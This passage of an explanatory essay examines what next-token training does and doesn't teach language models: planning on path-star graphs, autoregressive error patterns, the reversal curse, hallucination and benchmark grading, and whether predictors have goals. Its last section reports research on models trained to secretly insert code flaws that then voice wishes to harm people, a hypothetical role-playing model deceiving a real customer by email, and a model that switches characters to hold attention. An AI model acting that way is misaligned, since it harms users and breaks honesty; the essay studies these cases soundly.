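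These changes all give the model easier versions of the same problem. For instance, finding 88 takes one step back if the goal is 20 and two if the goal is 3. A model that has learned the one-step case can add a step to solve the two-step case, so it no longer has to discover the whole method at once. Most of the changes leave the shortcut available, and all of them keep next-token prediction with teacher forcing.

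Frydenlund concludes that the original claim about next-token prediction is unfounded or "at least extremely limited". "Extremely limited" seems closer, because the changes worked only on small graphs and became unreliable as the arms grew longer or more numerous. Changing the goal worked in only 3 of 20 runs under the original conditions, in which the model trained repeatedly on a fixed set of graphs and the question came last.

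Frydenlund also questions whether the task tests planning. Working backwards involves no choices, since only one connection leads to each node. In one variation, models correctly listed the first and last nodes of the arms but couldn't match them up. They had not learned to piece together an arm from scattered connections. Frydenlund's objection to the task's name is fair, but the failure still matters because many plans also depend on chaining facts together before acting.

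In another of Frydenlund's experiments, models could write a chain of thought listing the nodes of the correct arm in any order before giving the path. Starting at the goal and working back would have made this easy, but the models didn't discover that order on their own. Next-token training taught it readily when the training text showed it.

### How many hidden steps can training find?

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how far ahead models can plan without writing out intermediate steps. They asked each model only for the first step and trained it on arms of a single length, so it had no easier versions to learn from. They defined depth as the number of nodes on each arm after the start, so the example above has a depth of four.

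| Model | Greatest depth at which it beat guessing |
|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million weights, trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained further on the task | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, trained further on the task | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with examples in the prompt and written reasoning switched off | 7 |

Bachmann and Nagarajan's smallest graphs had a depth of four, so the two studies' results are consistent. A small transformer could have solved a graph one node shallower. The difference between the first and third rows is surprisingly small, given how much larger GPT-4o is. Size helped much more with the number of arms than with depth. The tiny transformer couldn't handle ten arms even at a depth of three, while Qwen2.5-7B solved that version perfectly.

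The limit is mostly on which methods training can discover. Models trained directly at depths of six, seven or eight never did better than guessing, but some models that learned the method at a depth of five could extend it well enough to beat guessing at a depth of eight. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers, trained on a mixture of shallow and deep problems, searched at least 15 steps ahead without writing anything.

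Next-token training succeeded when the text included the steps of the backward search. Xu and colleagues trained models on such text, and the models solved graphs with a depth of 20 after only 20 training updates.

Next-token training also works well on one version of the task without any written steps. In the original task, each prompt describes a new graph. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) instead used one large graph and had the model memorise the graph's connections in its weights. They trained the model to name the first step towards 75% of the arms' ends and tested it on the remaining ends. On graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, its accuracy was as high as 100%, although some paths were ten steps long and it had never trained on the later steps of any path.

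The model had learned similar representations for nodes on the same arm, even when it trained only on single connections. It could find the first step by picking the start's neighbour whose representation was closest to the goal's, which takes one comparison instead of ten look-ups. It is unclear why networks organise their memory this way, since storing each connection separately would fit the training data equally well and take less training to learn. The result suggests that models may look ahead more easily through facts they learned well in training than through facts in the prompt. Nagarajan co-wrote both this paper and the original one.

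Next-token training can fail to teach planning, but only when four conditions hold at once: the right token depends on a chain of unwritten steps, the information is new, the later tokens are easy to predict from the earlier ones, and the training data include no simpler cases to build on. Much human writing probably doesn't meet all four. A collection of recipes, for example, contains simple dishes as well as elaborate ones.

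### Predicting more than the next token

Researchers have also tried changing the objective. In multi-token prediction, the network has k outputs at each position, and output m predicts the token m places ahead:

loss at each position = −(1/k) × Σₘ log pₘ(token m places ahead | tokens so far)

When k = 1, multi-token prediction is next-token prediction. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, compared the two training methods on graphs with two arms. Accuracy with next-token training stayed at 50% however much data they used. Training the model to predict one extra token raised accuracy to 100% with 500,000 examples. Both trained models wrote one token at a time using only their first output, so writing that way can't explain why next-token training failed.

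In the three-armed example, the second output has to predict 3 after "12, 88", which is one step back from the goal, and 20 after "12", which is two steps back. The node 88 is three steps back. The second output therefore gives the model the same easier problems as Frydenlund's changes to the data. Huang and colleagues traced the learning process in a very small network with a three-node path. The second output had to predict the goal, which taught the first layer to attend to the goal in the prompt. The second layer could then find the node that leads to the goal. The network trained only on the next token showed no such pattern.

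They also tested graphs that branch at every node, where looking up the previous node isn't enough. Next-token training made progress on these graphs, but multi-token training usually did better, so the advantage of multi-token training doesn't come only from blocking the shortcut. On logical formulas like those Lin and colleagues used to show the limits of next-token models, a network trained to predict the next token found correct solutions 10.4% of the time, compared with 87.5% for one that predicted seven tokens at once. The gain was much smaller on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, where the success rate rose from 60.3% to 64.9%.

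Multi-token prediction isn't a complete solution. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), it failed on graphs with five arms of five nodes each, even with four outputs. Training a model to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they would appear gave perfect accuracy on the same graphs. Teoh and colleagues found that several multi-token methods made models trained on short stories worse at predicting the next token, although their own method, in which a network predicts its next activations, did not. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) keeps the training objective but inserts later parts of a path into the training text as subgoals.

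According to Huang and colleagues, leading models such as DeepSeek-V3 already use multi-token prediction. For those models, even pretraining isn't purely next-token prediction.

A planning failure needn't produce wrong answers. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, studied originality, using the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline comes last, but the writer has to think of it first, because it connects shoes with spies. In their simplest imitation of this, a model learns a network of parents and children and must write two siblings followed by their shared parent. They scored models by:

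originality = number of different outputs that are valid and not in the training data ÷ number of outputs

On a Gemma model with 2 billion weights, teacherless training produced higher scores and less copying than next-token training on all four tasks. The next-token models learned the tasks, but less well than the teacherless models did from the same data. This failure is milder than the one on the path-star task, but it appeared when the model had to look only two tokens ahead. It can also be harder to avoid. Writing the parent first makes the sibling task easier, but some of the other tasks, such as finding three nodes that all connect to one another, require planning whatever order the model writes in.

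Another remedy was to put a random string at the start of each training example. Given a new random string for each output, the model could produce varied, original outputs even when it always chose the most likely token. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that the string lets the model select one idea before it begins, so it doesn't have to process many possible ideas at every token.

### Planning problems for full-size models

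Kambhampati's group built the best-known planning test for language models, PlanBench, in 2022. In one of its tasks, Blocks World, a model can hold only one block at a time and can't pick up a block that has another on top (*Search, Fail, Recover*, 2026). One illegal move ruins the plan, so the model has to track the stacks through every move. The disguised version renames the actions and relations, which made GPT-4's performance collapse. In an example from *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026), "on" becomes "pred7" and "stack" becomes "act3".

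In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason in writing before answering. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, called its results a "quantum improvement" after two years of slow progress, though still far from a perfect score. A follow-up, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), found large gains on scheduling problems too, but noted that o1 was expensive to run and offered no guarantee that its plans would work. With a separate program checking the plans, the combined system could guarantee that any plan it accepted was correct.

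The latest models do much better. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, 2025) compares them with the best conventional planning software on 360 new problems based on the most recent International Planning Competition. A program checked every plan. GPT-3.5 solved none of the problems, while GPT-5 did about as well as the conventional planners. Disguising the names in the problems made the models worse, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still competed with the strongest conventional planners. Familiar wording helps, but it can't account for most of what these models can do.

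A model can sometimes score well on a planning test without much foresight. In Blocks World, it could put every block on the table and then rebuild the stacks from the bottom up, which works for any problem. A shortcut like this is less likely to explain success on the competition problems, because they are challenging even for planning software built on decades of research on search.

### What taught these models to plan?

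The competition results refute the claim that language models cannot plan, at least in Kambhampati's sense of producing a sequence of actions that works. A critic could reply that o1 and its successors are a new kind of system, and Valmeekam and colleagues do call them "large reasoning models". The distinction is reasonable, but a critic who relies on it gives up part of the original argument, because these systems still write one token at a time.

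The same results don't show that next-token training alone teaches planning, because the recent systems were also trained with reinforcement learning and write a chain of thought before they answer. The path-star experiments suggest that the chain of thought matters a great deal. Models that used one reached a depth of 20 almost immediately, while GPT-5.4 got no further than a depth of seven without one, and its reinforcement learning may have helped it get that far.

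In reinforcement learning, the model continues from its own first step instead of being given the correct prefix. In the path-star task, a model that chose the wrong arm would end up at the wrong node and score zero, even if it followed the connections correctly. But this wouldn't necessarily teach it to choose the right arm. If it had to name the first step without writing out any working, it would still do no better than guessing until it had learned the complete method. Reinforcement learning probably helps more when the model can write at length, because it can then try different ways of working through a problem and training can reinforce the ones that succeed.

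Next-token training can also teach such methods when the text shows them, but human writing often doesn't. People publish the finished proof or the final itinerary and leave out most of the false starts, so a model trained on those documents learns to predict conclusions from few examples of the search that produced them. We can't work out from benchmark scores how much of the recent progress came from better text, larger models or reinforcement learning, because all three changed between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5. A clearer test would be to give a base model and its reinforcement-trained successor the same new planning problems and the same room to write out their working.

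## What marks does the objective leave on behaviour?

The training objective is a fairly good guide to where a language model will make mistakes, though a poor one to what it can never do. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) used the objective to predict where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would make mistakes. ("Autoregression" here means next-token prediction.) Its method, borrowed from biology and cognitive science, is to find out what problem shaped a system and use that to predict how the system will behave. Clark's nutcracker, for example, is a bird that stores thousands of seeds each year and returns for them months later, so we would expect it to remember places well. It does better on tests of spatial memory than the related scrub jay, which depends much less on stored seeds.

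The problem that shaped language models is predicting internet text, and McCoy and colleagues derived three predictions from this:

- Models will do better on tasks that are common in internet text than on rare tasks that are no harder.
- They will do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text.
- They will sometimes do better when the input is a likely piece of text, but this effect will be weaker.

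The predictions cover even tasks with a single correct answer, where probability shouldn't matter. In each prediction, McCoy and colleagues say that one task is harder than another for a language model, and they make clear that they aren't claiming models can't do the harder one. They are predicting a tendency that training on the objective encourages, and that other data, further training or a better prompt may weaken or remove. A limit, by contrast, would apply to every model trained on the objective, whatever else its developers did.

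### Likely answers and common tasks

One of their tasks was to decode shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!" The researchers took 100 ordinary sentences from a news site, replaced some of the words to make a less likely set, and then shuffled the words of those altered sentences to make a very unlikely set. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly but only 13% of the shuffled ones.

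Its mistakes were revealing. When the researchers encoded the question "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own". Bayes' rule explains why a predictor would do this:

P(answer | coded text) ∝ P(coded text | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the coded letters, and the second measures how likely the answer is as English. For someone who has mastered the cipher, only one answer fits, so the second factor makes no difference. It matters when the decoder is unsure. Suppose the letters favour "owl" by 20 to 1, but "own" is 1,000 times more likely after "a bridge of their". Overall, "own" is then the better guess by 50 to 1. If the letters favoured "owl" by a million to one, "owl" would win by 1,000 to 1. The effect should therefore fade as a model gets better at the task. (McCoy and colleagues don't claim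 that the network performs this calculation. In Marr's terms, they are describing what it computes, not how.)

GPT-4 was very bad at decoding some ciphers, and its answers sometimes had almost no connection to the encoded letters. Given a sentence about a doctor of humanities, encoded by shifting each letter 10 places in the alphabet, it wrote the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

Three other tasks showed the same pattern:

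| Task | GPT-4's accuracy when the answer was a likely sentence | When it was an unlikely one |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a reversed sentence back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Translating from Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

To test the effect of how common a task is, the researchers paired common tasks with rare variants:

| Common task | GPT-4's accuracy | Rare variant | GPT-4's accuracy |
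|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of some words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Decode a shift of 3 | 76% | Decode a shift of 2 | 2% |

The first formula in the third row appears often in ordinary text because it converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and a shift of 3 is well known because Julius Caesar used it. Sorting also provides a check. In a large sample of web text, alphabetical order came up about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, while numbers in ascending and descending order came up about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in both directions (82% and 80%).

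Difficulty can't explain the cipher results, since GPT-4 was also 82% accurate on a shift of 1. Frequency doesn't fully explain them either, because GPT-4 did worse on a shift of 13 than on shifts of 1 and 3, even though 13 was by far the most common shift in the researchers' sample. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training text contained a different mix of documents from their sample.

When GPT-4 counted the items in a list, its accuracy depended more on how often the correct number appears in text than on the length of the list. For lists of characters, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the number's frequency and 0.76 with its size. In one example, GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters but also answered "30" when there were 29.

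The effect of the input was weak, as predicted. When GPT-4 encoded sentences with a shift of 13, it got 21% of the ordinary ones right and 11% of the shuffled ones, and several other tasks showed no significant difference. Birthdays were the exception. GPT-4 gave the right date for 99% of the public figures who appear most often in web text, but for only 23% of those who appear least often. No rule connects a name to a birthday, so a model must have learned each one.

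GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 single-token words correctly when McCoy and colleagues tested it, so its trouble with ciphers and acronyms is hard to attribute to receiving tokens rather than letters. However, these effects depend on the training data as much as on the objective. A model trained to predict text in which all 25 cipher shifts were equally common would not be expected to do best on three of them. People also make similar mistakes, for example when proofreading their own writing, so the mistakes are not unique to next-token prediction. The results are still impressive, because McCoy and colleagues derived such specific weaknesses from the way the models were trained.

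### What changed with reasoning models

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

The difference between common and rare tasks shrank the most. For example, o1 was 100% accurate at joining first letters and 99.9% accurate at joining second letters. Scores this high could hide a remaining difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was again better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. When the encoded sentences were less likely, it was better at decoding the common shift of 13 than a shift of 12.

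The probability of the answer still affected o1's accuracy. On ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. It was much better than GPT-4 on both kinds of sentence, but its gap of 45 percentage points was no smaller than GPT-4's gap of 38. It also tended to write more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely. For ciphers and acronyms, it wrote far more tokens on the rare variant of the task even though its accuracy was nearly the same on both variants, so accuracy alone misses some of the extra difficulty.

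McCoy and colleagues suggest two reasons why the effect survived. The model still generates its reasoning token by token, with a bias towards likely text, and it may also favour lines of reasoning that lead to plausible answers. They mention letting a model run code as one remedy, since a decoding program works equally well on "owl" and "own".

Models have improved a lot since that preview of o1, so the 47% figure is weak evidence of what current models can do. The predictions are about which cases are harder, and researchers could test them on any model by using tasks difficult enough to cause mistakes.

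### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" can fail to learn that B is A. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), Berglund's team had GPT-4 make up names and descriptions of celebrities, then paired them at random so that no model could already know the facts. They trained models further on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When they gave a model the description, it was no more likely to produce the right name than random words.

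Left-to-right training explains this well. As the network processes the sentence, it predicts the description from the name, and training adjusts the weights to make that prediction better. It predicts the name only from whatever came before the name. At no point does it have to predict the name from the description, so the sentence gives it no direct training in doing so. (This applies to facts stored in the weights. If the sentence is in the prompt, the network can use attention to look back at either half.)

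The reversal curse is a failure to generalise that next-token training allows but doesn't require. If a training text stated many facts in both orders, a network that stored each fact in a way that worked in both directions would predict the second statement better and have a lower loss.

Changing the training objective can largely remove the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to infer "B is A". In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), Llama scored 0% on a reversed task, while GLM, a model trained to fill in gaps in text, scored about 80%. The two models differ in other ways too, but further training Llama with a different objective raised its score by about 70 percentage points.

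Changing the training text can also help. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and certain other phrases intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than standard models trained with the same amount of computation. They still learned by predicting the next token, as did the models that solved the path-star task by writing the path in reverse.

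More ordinary training data does not completely solve the problem. Golovneva and colleagues point out that it appears even with trillions of training tokens, because a few facts account for most mentions and many are rare. Web text is likely to state a famous fact in both orders, so a model can learn each direction separately, but an obscure fact may appear only once, in one order. We should therefore expect the curse to be hard to notice in everyday use of current models and easier to find with obscure facts, unless developers add reversed or reworded text. Research continues, and *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) examines training in both directions.

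### Why models invent facts

Language models sometimes state false things confidently, which researchers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Pretraining pushes a model towards a similar kind of calibration. If a model gave too little probability to a whole group of statements, raising all their probabilities by the same factor would reduce its loss, so training tends to correct the imbalance. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning.

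Imitating text leads a model to make errors about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears only once. Alan Turing showed that the share of items seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. So about 20% of the birthday statements in new text will be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. Human writing that mentions someone's birthday usually gives the date, so a model that imitates it will give a date for these people too. It will almost always be wrong, because there are 365 dates to choose from.

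Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this that holds with at least 99% probability for N training examples:

error rate ≥ share of facts seen once − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

If a perfectly calibrated model is trained on 100 million examples and 20% of the facts appear only once, its error rate must be at least 18%. The errors needn't be about the facts that appeared once, such as a person's birthday, since a model could memorise those. The 20% share matters because it indicates how much the model has never seen.

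Kalai and Santosh Vempala had proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which left out prompts and the option of answering "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier result makes two claims: that a calibrated model must invent some facts, and that it will do so at a rate close to the probability of facts missing from its training data. The second claim is harder to apply to real models. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tried to measure how strongly facts seen once and miscalibration affect hallucination, and the results varied greatly between models and datasets. The theory is therefore more useful for predicting which kinds of fact a model will get wrong than how often it will get them wrong.

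Kalai and colleagues say that the argument applies to any model fitted to the overall distribution of text, whether or not it writes one token at a time. So invented facts come from a feature of pretraining that next-token prediction shares with other ways of learning to imitate text.

They also reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable for all language models. A program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, use a calculator for sums and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never invent a fact, though it would be very poor at predicting human writing. Some errors are not caused by missing facts. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, while the reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

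Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so even an unlikely guess is a better strategy than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this all-or-nothing grading.

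"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling models to answer only if they are more than, for example, 90% confident, then giving one point for each correct answer and deducting nine for each mistake. An answer with a 95% chance of being right would earn 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points on average, while one with a 60% chance would lose 3 points. The paper's explanation of how benchmarks affect models is plausible but less secure than its theorem. Benchmarks affect a model's habits only if developers train for high scores or use the scores to choose between versions, and the paper doesn't measure how much they do.

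### How much models differ

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, made the same complaint about grading when it introduced a benchmark of factual questions that penalises wrong answers. It measures how readily a model guesses with what it calls the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ all responses that were not correct

The responses that were not correct include partial answers and refusals. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines the other 30, its rate is 10 wrong answers out of 40 responses that were not correct, or 25%.

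On the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4%, Gemini 4 Carbon 11%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 59% in autumn 2026. Only Claude Fable 5.2 answered a larger share of the questions correctly than Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), so Astra's guessing isn't due to unusually little knowledge. A low rate doesn't mean a model knows a lot, either. The lowest rate on an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, was 1%, from a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B.

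The rate can also change quickly from one model to the next. Gemini 3 Pro's was 88%, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Its successor's was 38 percentage points lower, as reported in The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. (Artificial Analysis has since removed the easiest questions, so these figures aren't strictly comparable with those from autumn 2026.)

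As far as is publicly known, all these models were first pretrained on next-token prediction or something very similar. Their rates of guessing still range from 4% to 59%, so the objective alone doesn't determine how often a model guesses. It gives models a tendency to invent facts, but developers can evidently reduce that tendency a great deal. The scores don't show how, because the models also differ in size, data and post-training.

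The incentives have begun to change as well. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this test 10% of the weight in the company's overall index and a low hallucination rate another 5%. Suppose a model has answered 60 of 100 questions correctly and declined the other 40. If it guesses on one of those 40, a correct answer adds 0.1 points to its index score out of 100, and a wrong one subtracts 0.125. Guessing raises its expected score only if it has more than about a 56% chance of being right.

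## Can a system trained to predict have goals?

Critics argue that a language model can't have goals because training rewarded it only for accuracy about text. Their argument bears on three claims that are easy to confuse. It is good against the claim that a model wants to predict well, poor against the claim that it represents the goals of the people it writes as, and incomplete against the claim that it pursues goals of its own across a task.

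### Does a model want to predict well?

Training could select a language model for accurate next-token predictions without making accurate prediction its goal, just as most animals reproduce without any concept of descendants.

*Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, describes how we would expect a system that valued predicting text to behave. It would try to make text easier to predict, get better at predicting, and avoid being shut down. Pretraining rewards none of these behaviors. The text is fixed in advance, so the network's predictions never influence what it has to predict next.

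If the training text is a record of fair coin flips, the lowest average loss the network can expect is log 2, or about 0.69 per flip, which it gets by giving heads and tails a probability of 50% each. It can't lower this loss by making the coin land on heads more often. If developers instead scored the network on how well it predicted text it had written itself, it could reach a loss of zero by writing "heads" forever. That objective would reward making the world more predictable, but developers don't use it in pretraining.

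This doesn't rule out a network that wants to predict well. Such a network could have the same loss as one without that goal, so training might not remove the goal if it arose. But there is no reason to assume that it does arise. The essay compares calling a model an agent that cares only about role-play to calling physics an agent that cares only about obeying the laws of physics.

### Writing as people who have goals

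Most text comes from people who were trying to achieve something, and a model can predict the text better if it can infer their goal. A customer who opens a review by complaining about a toaster probably won't end by recommending it. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes a writer who has beliefs and desires, forms an intention to communicate something, and then writes. The network receives only the words, but the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions affect which words come next.

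Andreas demonstrated this with an artificial encyclopedia. Some of its authors believed one set of statements, A, some believed another set, B, and the rest believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article listed ten statements by a single unnamed author. Suppose the sets don't overlap and authors who believe both draw on them equally. If the first five statements all come from A, the author is 32 times as likely to believe only A as to believe both. The next statement then has about a 98% chance of coming from A. A network that ignored the author would put that chance at 50% and have a much higher loss.

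Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 of these articles. A linear probe of its activations at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average activations for A-type articles, it wrote A-type articles 89% of the time.

The encyclopedia example tests only beliefs. For intentions, Andreas cites an earlier study in which researchers trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. One neuron indicated with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive or negative, and fixing that neuron at a high or low value made the network write praise or complaints. Praising a product is a very simple aim, but the network had a representation of it that controlled what the network wrote.

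The evidence about more general desires is weaker. On questions that people often answer wrongly online, a language model gave truthful answers about 38% of the time with an ordinary prompt. The rate rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. The model may have represented the professor's desire to be truthful, or it may only have matched the style of the prompt. Andreas acknowledges that such studies find narrow representations of belief and desire, not general-purpose ones.

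Newer models handle more complicated motives. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave a base model the start of a story in which Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. The model wrote that David had secretly been pursuing the same job and gave her a lukewarm reference. Writing that continuation is hard without some representation of what both people want.

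### Whose goal is it?

*Simulators* distinguishes between the model, which it calls a simulator, and the characters the model simulates. Shakespeare and Macbeth differ in a similar way, since Macbeth's wish to be king of Scotland doesn't mean Shakespeare had it too. The paper argues that a model trained to predict can simulate characters with any goals, pursued with any degree of skill up to the limits of the model's own ability. The same model can write a villain's scheme and then the careless mistake that ruins it, and it stops simulating the villain and his goals when the scene changes.

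In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue that the model underlying a chatbot has no goals of its own and that "it is role-play all the way down". They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. At the end the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers, but if the user regenerates that last reply, it may name a different one that fits just as well, because it never settled on an object. They think a chatbot similarly never settles on one character, only on a range of characters consistent with the conversation so far.

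A simulated goal can still have all the effects that a goal normally has. If a character in the text wants to deceive a customer, the model chooses words that would deceive one. If the model is connected to email, it may deceive a real customer, even though it is only playing a part. Shanahan and his co-authors make this point, and say that the difference between acting for oneself and role-playing it then starts to look "a little moot". The fact that the same network could have played an honest salesman does little to weaken the point. A laptop can run a chess program that tries to win or one that tries to lose, but the first program is no less aimed at winning because the laptop could have run the second.

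The two sides partly describe different things. A base model's weights don't favour the same character's goals in every text, but a particular run can still contain something that works like a goal for as long as the text calls for it. The twenty questions example is also weaker when the prompt states the goal, because the goal is then present every time the user regenerates the reply.

### How post-training selects a character

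Shanahan and colleagues, writing about base models, warned that the distinction between the model and its characters might break down after further training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, argue that it mostly still holds. On their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Each training example makes the model more likely to play the sort of character who would have written it.

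When researchers trained models to insert security flaws into code without being asked, the models also began to say they wanted to harm people. This didn't happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for flawed code. Writing bad code on request is compatible with being helpful, while slipping it in secretly suggests malice. In GPT-4o, researchers traced the change to a pattern of activations that also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this pattern made the harmful behaviour more common and weakening it made the behaviour rarer, so the pattern helps cause it.

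Other studies support parts of the account. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on third-person stories about human characters, and the characters' traits carried over to the assistant, although the stories gave no direct evidence about it. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that probes could read emotional content from the activations of base models as well as instruction-tuned ones, so post-training had not created that representation. Post-training also seems to narrow the range of characters. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), people varied their approach across 1,280 situations where someone wanted advice, while three leading models defaulted to a single reassuring manner. Versions of an open model, OLMo-3-7B, shifted towards reassurance after post-training.

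What a model writes about its own goals is poor evidence of what they are. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, including a phrase about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". Its training probably never rewarded making paperclips, but stories about dangerous AI often mention it.

A coin-flip test produced more interesting evidence. A user's message described two tasks for the assistant, said that a coin flip would decide between them, and ended just before the result. In one version, heads meant calculating the odds of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, it consistently favoured the result that led to the task it usually prefers, while its base model typically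 gave each result about 50%.

A pure predictor should behave like the base model here, so post-training had changed more than how the model writes the assistant's lines. That doesn't establish that the network prefers one task to the other. It may have learned to avoid any text that leads towards serious harm. When the researchers gave it the beginning of instructions for making anthrax, with no user or assistant in the text, it always changed the subject.

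Marks and colleagues are unsure whether all of a model's goals belong to its characters. On one view, the network is like an operating system with no aims of its own. On the opposite view, it is like an alien creature wearing the assistant as a mask. They also describe a possibility in between. A model trained to keep users talking might learn to switch characters whenever the current one gets boring. The switching would serve the aim of holding the user's attention even if no character had that aim, so someone who studied only the characters' motives would miss it.

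### When training rewards results

A model is unlikely to develop a preference for predictable text in pretraining, because its output doesn't affect what it sees next. In reinforcement learning it does, and the model's score depends on how things turn out. Suppose a coding agent succeeds 90% of the time if it runs the tests before submitting its work, and 50% if it doesn't. Reinforcement learning will make it more likely to run the tests, even if programmers rarely mention doing so in its pretraining text.

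Reinforcement learning can also produce goal-directed behaviour without human examples to imitate. Marks and colleagues point out that networks with random starting weights have learned to play chess, shogi and Go better than any person, without seeing any human games. In language models, reinforcement learning may reduce the effect of a role assigned in the prompt. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) found that models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers were less sensitive to persona instructions than models trained to copy good answers.

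But selecting a network for its results doesn't guarantee that it values those results, just as selecting for accuracy doesn't guarantee that it values accuracy. The coding agent might run the tests because it represents working code as its aim, or purely out of habit. An agent with that aim would behave differently from one with only the habit just in cases where the habit stops being useful, for instance if the tests were no longer related to the code.

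### How goal-directed are the models?

A model that fails at a task may lack the ability, or it may not be using the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with a ratio:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Suppose random choices give an average height of 15 cm, the model averages 16.5 cm, and full use of its abilities would give 17 cm. The model gains 1.5 cm over random choices out of a possible 2 cm, so its score is 0.75. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it makes full use of them.

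To estimate how well a model would do if it fully used its abilities, Everitt and colleagues tested each ability separately. They first asked each model only to find a block's height, then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured as carefully while building. The blocks were 5 to 10 cm tall, and each measurement had a random error of about 10%. One measurement of an 8 cm block is typically off by about 0.8 cm, but the average of 16 is off by only about 0.2 cm.

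In spring 2025, researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Several scored full marks when they only had to say how to divide blocks into two equal towers, but none clearly did when they had to gather information first. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, then built the wrong towers without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat but didn't fully fix the problem.

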